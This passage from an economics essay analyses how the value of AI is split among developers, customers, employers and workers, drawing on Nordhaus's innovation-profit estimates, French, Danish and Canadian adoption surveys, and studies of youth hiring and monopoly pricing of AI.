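Interconnects expects a mixture of the two patterns. A few frontier developers would form an oligopoly like the cloud market, while open models would create more value overall, divided into small shares among many firms. This fits the evidence better than either extreme, because older capabilities have become very cheap but only a few companies can offer the newest ones. The mixture would not last if open developers ran out of money or if one closed developer pulled far ahead.

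### How much customers keep

Innovators have kept very little of the value they created. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (William Nordhaus, 2004) estimates that American innovators captured about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices and better products.

Nordhaus's figure combines a small initial share with fast imitation. Innovators captured about 7% of the value at first, and this share shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up. If an innovation's yearly value stays constant, the innovator's share of its total value is

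$$a\,\frac{\rho}{\rho+\lambda}$$

where *a* is the initial share, λ is the rate at which it shrinks, and ρ is the discount rate, which makes future benefits count for less than present ones. With a discount rate of 9%, an initial share of 7% and a shrinkage of 20% give 2.2%.

We can apply the same reasoning to the length of an AI lead. In the earlier example, a developer with no competition took two-thirds of the value its sales created. Suppose it keeps that position until rivals push its profit to zero. The next table gives its share of the innovation's total value for leads of different lengths, again at a discount rate of 9%.

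| Length of monopoly | Developer's share |
|---|---|
| Six months | 3% |
| Two years | 11% |
| Ten years | 40% |
| Permanent | 67% |

Even a developer that charged full monopoly prices would keep about as small a share of the value as Nordhaus's innovators did if its lead lasted only six months. If the monopoly were permanent, the developer would keep most of the value. The higher price would also lead customers to buy fewer tasks, and the percentages don't include what they would lose by going without them.

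The 2.2% is an average for the whole economy, based on profits that Nordhaus inferred from productivity and price data. It may not apply to AI, especially to chipmakers. Nvidia's latest quarterly profit, annualized, is about $260 billion. If that were 7% of the value AI now creates, that value would be about $3.7 trillion a year, more than thirty times Azhar's estimate of customer spending. Nvidia is probably either capturing a larger share than past innovators did or collecting investors' money for benefits that have yet to arrive.

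Consumers seem to receive a lot of value from AI that they don't pay for. Nagle and Yue cite an estimate by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that chatbots such as ChatGPT produce $97 billion in consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. The estimate comes from surveys, and people may misjudge how much they would miss a product they use every day.

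Adding Azhar's $110 billion of spending to that surplus gives a total value of $207 billion, of which users keep 47%. Atlanta Fed (2026) gives a broader spending figure, $280 billion of expected AI investment by American private firms in 2026, which would lower the users' share to 26%. Both percentages are probably too low, because the spending includes purchases by businesses while the surplus leaves out what those businesses gain. The figures also cover different years and countries, so both shares are rough estimates.

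A lasting monopoly could take more from its customers than the earlier example suggests, because the developer in that example charged everyone the same price. A developer sees what customers use its model for, and could charge a drug company far more than a student for the same number of tokens. Toulouse School of Economics interprets today's simple prices per token as a sign that companies are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. A company without rivals would have less reason to put growth first.

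If the leader keeps its best model private, customers who would have paid the full $0.50 premium in the first pricing example lose nothing, because at that price they would be no better off than with the follower's model. Customers lose more if they would have paid less than the model was worth to them, or if no other model can do their tasks.

The leader might also use a withheld model to compete with its former customers. For example, it could design and patent medicines itself instead of selling a drug company access to the model. Patients might still benefit, but they would pay whatever the AI developer charged, and the drug company would lose its profit to the developer. The public can also benefit from a model it can't use, as software users did when Anthropic's chosen partners fixed bugs with Claude Mythos Preview.

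## How the gains reach employers and workers

A cheap, capable model raises incomes only after an employer adopts it and gets more output from its staff. The gain then goes to workers as pay, owners as profit, customers as lower prices, or the AI company as fees. The process can stall at any step. For example, an insurer may not use a claims model because its old files are on paper. Even if the insurer scans them, a clerk who saves an hour a day won't increase output unless there are more claims to handle.

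Genre and Parpais (2026), in *AI is gaining ground in French firms*, traced most of these steps in a survey of about 7,000 firms for the Banque de France, the French central bank. In early 2026, 67% of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI. Of those users, 31% (about 21% of all the firms) had seen productivity gains. Only 1% of users had cut their prices because of AI, while 4% had raised them, so customers had received very little of the gain. The survey doesn't show how the firms divided the rest between profits, pay and the cost of AI.

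Workers in Denmark received little of the gain from AI chatbots. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matched surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to official pay records. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time, but only 3% to 7% of that productivity gain reached them as higher pay. For someone who earns €40,000 a year, that is about €60. These workers were using the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, so the time savings are probably larger now, but better AI doesn't by itself give workers more bargaining power.

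Gains in particular jobs also look smaller when spread over a whole economy. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI takes on by the average cost saving. With 4.6% of tasks and a saving of 14.4%, productivity rises by about 0.66% over ten years. He drew the savings from experiments with early chatbots, so the estimate is probably too low for agents that can do a day's work. If AI took on 20% of tasks with a 30% saving, the same formula would give 6%.

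### Which firms, workers and countries use AI

Estimates of AI adoption differ because surveys count different things. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The French survey came later, left out the smallest of these firms, and included firms that were only experimenting with AI.

| Survey | Type of AI | All firms | Smallest firms | Largest firms |
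|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, EU, 2025 | Any | 20% | 17% (10–49 employees) | 55% (250 or more) |
| Genre and Parpais, France, 2026 | Generative | 67% | 64% (20–49) | 83% (1,000 or more) |
| Genre and Parpais, France, 2026 | Predictive | 35% | 31% (20–49) | 60% (1,000 or more) |

Predictive AI, such as systems that forecast or classify, often needs well-organised data and links to a firm's other software. The largest French firms are nearly twice as likely as the smallest to use it, but only 1.3 times as likely to use generative AI, which any employee can open in a browser. The spread of cheap models has therefore helped small employers start using AI.

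Most of this use is shallow. Among French firms that use AI, 74% use it mainly for support work such as sales and administration, and 14% use it mainly in production. A third of information and communication firms use generative AI intensively, compared with 6% of manufacturers.

Lower prices would probably not lead many more firms to adopt AI. Only 9% of French firms that don't use AI named cost as an obstacle, while 49% could not identify a use for it. Among firms already using it, 17% named cost and 33% named a lack of technical skills. Price may matter more as firms move from chatbots to agents, which work for longer and use far more computing power.

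Workers may use AI even where their employer has no plan for it. The share of Canadian workers using generative AI rose from 17% in September 2024 to 30% in July 2025, according to Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026). Workers with a university degree were five times as likely to use it as those with a high school diploma or less. By March 2026, 35.9% of workers had used it at work in the previous year, according to *How AI is changing the workplace* (Liang, 2026). The share was 65.6% in professional, scientific and technical services and 16.3% in hotels and restaurants. Yet 52.7% of businesses had no plans to use AI, according to *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026).

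Differences between countries are larger. In Eurostat's 2025 survey, 42% of Danish firms used AI, compared with 5% of Romanian firms. Anthropic's Economic Index for September 2025 found that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from the size of the country's working-age population, while people in India used it about a quarter as much as expected. Anthropic's customers are a poor sample of all AI users, but the index shows how unevenly people use a product sold in both countries.

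Gaps in AI investment between euro-area countries could grow. Banque de France (2026) found a correlation of 55% between how much each country's firms had invested in AI and how much they planned to invest. Most of these countries buy their models from the same few American and Chinese developers, so close competition between developers would not remove the differences between countries.

### When everyone can buy the technology

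In the 2000s, the most productive firms pulled away from the rest even though firms had access to much the same computers and software. *The Best versus the Rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2016) defined the frontier as the most productive 5% of firms in each industry across 24 countries. From 2001 to 2013, output per worker in manufacturing grew by 2.8% a year at the frontier and 0.6% elsewhere. In services the figures were 3.6% and 0.4%. Over twelve years, those rates raise the ratio of frontier firms' output per worker to other firms' by about 30% in manufacturing and 46% in services.

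A large firm can spread the cost of retraining staff and redesigning its work over more sales. Market rules may also matter, since the gap in services grew most where governments had done least to open industries to competition. The top 5% of firms changed from year to year, however, so these figures don't mean that the same firms kept pulling ahead.

Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, in *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?* (2023), studied why leading American firms were facing less competition. They used a step-by-step model of innovation, like that of Aghion and colleagues, to compare four possible causes: lower corporate taxes, larger research subsidies, higher entry costs and a weaker flow of knowledge from leaders to followers. The weaker flow of knowledge best explained the trends they studied, which included higher markups and fewer new firms. But they inferred the weaker flow from how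 well the model reproduced those trends, because nobody can directly measure how much firms learn from one another.

AI seems likely to repeat this pattern when firms have to build it into their operations. Among French firms that use generative AI, 58% of those with more than 1,000 employees have AI assistants, compared with 32% of all those with at least 20 employees. These assistants often need access to internal documents and systems. Ordinary chatbots may be an exception, because a ten-person firm can use one almost as easily as a bank can.

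### What happens within a job

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, found that AI helped novices most. The study covered 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. An AI assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore. The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who were still waiting.

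The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. The gain was about 30% for less experienced and less skilled agents, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

The assistant had learned from earlier chats which replies worked, so it passed some of the best agents' methods on to the others. This narrows the gap between workers inside the company but could widen the gap between companies. A competitor could buy the same language model, but not the record of how this company's best agents solved its customers' problems.

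More capable agents may favour experienced workers. *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (Suproteem Sarkar, 2025) studied firms that used the programming tool Cursor. After Cursor's agent became the default, these firms accepted 39% more code changes into their projects, relative to a comparison group. Experienced programmers were more likely to accept the agent's work, perhaps because they gave it clearer instructions or could check the result faster. The number of changes is an imperfect measure of output, since an agent may split the same work into more pieces.

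METR's experiments with programmers show how quickly such findings go out of date. In early 2025 it randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced developers, who took 19% longer when they could use AI. In February 2026 METR reported that developers from the first experiment took an estimated 18% less time with newer tools, although the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Some developers had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the newer experiment probably missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time.

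A customer-support worker can see at once whether a suggested reply makes sense, but someone who gives an AI agent a day's work has to judge the finished product. Epoch AI found that no model met its standard for employees, even on work that models could complete, which suggests that the ability to judge such work is still valuable. A novice who can't yet tell good work from bad would gain less from an agent than from suggested replies.

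### Are young workers losing out?

The strongest evidence that AI is reducing opportunities for young people comes from American payroll data. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

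From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10% (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). A year earlier, this shortfall was 15%. Older workers had no comparable shortfall, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by 4%.

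Employment of young people fell mainly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace knowledge learned from books more easily than knowledge gained from experience, which young workers have less of.

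In France, permanent hiring of young people has also fallen more in occupations where AI can do or assist with the work, according to *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that this hiring fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed for people aged 21 to 29. The difference was smaller for older workers.

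But fewer French workers were also leaving their jobs, and total employment did not clearly differ between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. Suppose a firm with 100 employees normally loses and replaces 15 a year. If only ten leave and it hires ten, it still has 100 employees but offers five fewer openings, and people looking for their first job bear most of that loss.

Canada is the main counterexample. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI is driving the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*), and hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). In *The Weakest Link*, Royer and Tapp (2026) attribute more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring, which they find is concentrated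 among teenagers. Teenagers typically work in shops and restaurants, where AI can do little of the job, so a weak economy better explains the weak hiring among them.

AI may still affect some Canadian jobs. According to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*, Statistics Canada found a large fall in hiring for roles that involve a lot of coding, although almost 90% of firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment. Bank of Canada research finds that since 2019, unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI, but job losses in those occupations have not diverged from losses in others. The comparison begins three years before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't explain all of the increased difficulty in finding work.

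Remote work is another possible cause, because jobs people can do from home are often jobs language models can help with. The economists Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries. HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* reports that the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring largely disappeared when the two economists separated it from the effect of remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for remote work, but the gap they found remained. When two characteristics overlap this much, small differences in data and method can determine which one appears to be the cause.

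Comparing firms avoids part of this problem. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used data on 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms and counted a firm as an AI adopter if it advertised for people to integrate AI. According to AI World's summary, junior hiring slowed sharply at adopters from early 2023 while senior employment kept growing. But early adopters may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring. For instance, many technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic.

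Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford don't claim to have measured AI's causal effect. The gap they report shrinks when they adjust for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence between occupations also began before ChatGPT. In favor of an AI effect, the gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms or computing jobs.

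I find the case for an AI effect most convincing in programming. France's statistics office, INSEE (2026), reports that employment in computer programming has fallen over two years in both France and the United States, while the value the industry produces has risen. Young entrants have borne most of the decline in both countries. Falling demand for software would explain the job losses, but not why output rose at the same time.

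### Cheap AI compared with a single supplier

The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes two opposing effects. AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, but it can also make workers more productive and increase demand for them. Competition between AI suppliers affects both.

Suppose workers do 1,000 tasks that cost their employers between $10 and $50 each, spread evenly across that range, and AI can do every task equally well at a cost to the supplier of $10 per task. If many suppliers compete, the price falls to $10 and AI takes over all the tasks. A single supplier that has to charge everyone the same price makes the most profit at $30, and employers then use AI only for the more expensive half of the tasks.

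| AI supply | Tasks AI takes over | Saving for employers and their customers | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many suppliers | 1,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| One supplier, one price | 500 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| One supplier, a separate price for each task | 1,000 | Almost $0 | Almost $20,000 |

A monopoly therefore slows the replacement of workers only if it can't tell its customers apart. If it knows how much each employer pays for a task, it can charge slightly less than the worker does. AI then replaces workers as quickly as it would under competition, but the supplier keeps almost all the savings.

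The price of AI also affects how many new jobs offset the lost ones. Suppose AI raises output per worker by 15%, so a firm needs 13% less labour for each unit it produces. If AI costs almost nothing and the firm passes the whole saving to its customers, they buy more, and whether the firm needs more or fewer workers depends on how much more they buy. If a monopoly AI supplier takes the whole saving as fees, the firm's prices and sales stay the same, so it needs 13% less labour overall.

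| Rise in sales for each 1% cut in price | Change in jobs with cheap AI | Change in jobs if the AI supplier takes the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −7% | −13% |
| 1% | 0% | −13% |
| 2% | +15% | −13% |

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace workers but barely reduce costs, create little extra demand and so can be worse for labour than brilliant ones. A monopoly price could make even brilliant AI a so-so technology for the employer that buys it. A high price can therefore slow the replacement of workers while making each replacement worse for workers as a group.

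A survey of French firms gives little support to the hopeful view of cheap AI, in which lower prices create extra demand. More firms had raised prices because of AI than had cut them. Many were still paying to install it, so this could change, but firms that use or plan to use AI don't expect their prices to fall significantly over the next three years. The survey also shows little sign that AI is rapidly replacing workers, since only a net 2% of generative AI users had reduced their workforce.

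If AI eventually does every task in a job as well as a person, its price puts a ceiling on pay. No employer would pay $30 an hour for work AI does equally well for $5, unless customers preferred a person or the law required one. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 2024) models the spread of such AI through the economy and finds that wages can rise as long as enough valuable tasks still need people, but may collapse when too few remain. Competition between AI suppliers would lower the ceiling sooner, while a monopoly could keep it higher by charging more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have so far adjusted how many young people they hire rather than base pay, so this ceiling isn't yet visible in American payrolls.

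Workers' share of income can also fall when AI models are cheap but a few employers use them much better than the rest. David Autor and colleagues found in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020) that labour's share of American income had fallen largely because sales moved to firms that spend less of their income on labour. Suppose leading firms pay workers 50% of the value they add and other firms pay 70%. If the leaders grow from 30% of the economy to 60%, labour's share falls from 64% to 58%, even though every firm still pays workers the same share as before. Competition between AI developers would not prevent this, because the concentration is among the employers that buy their models.
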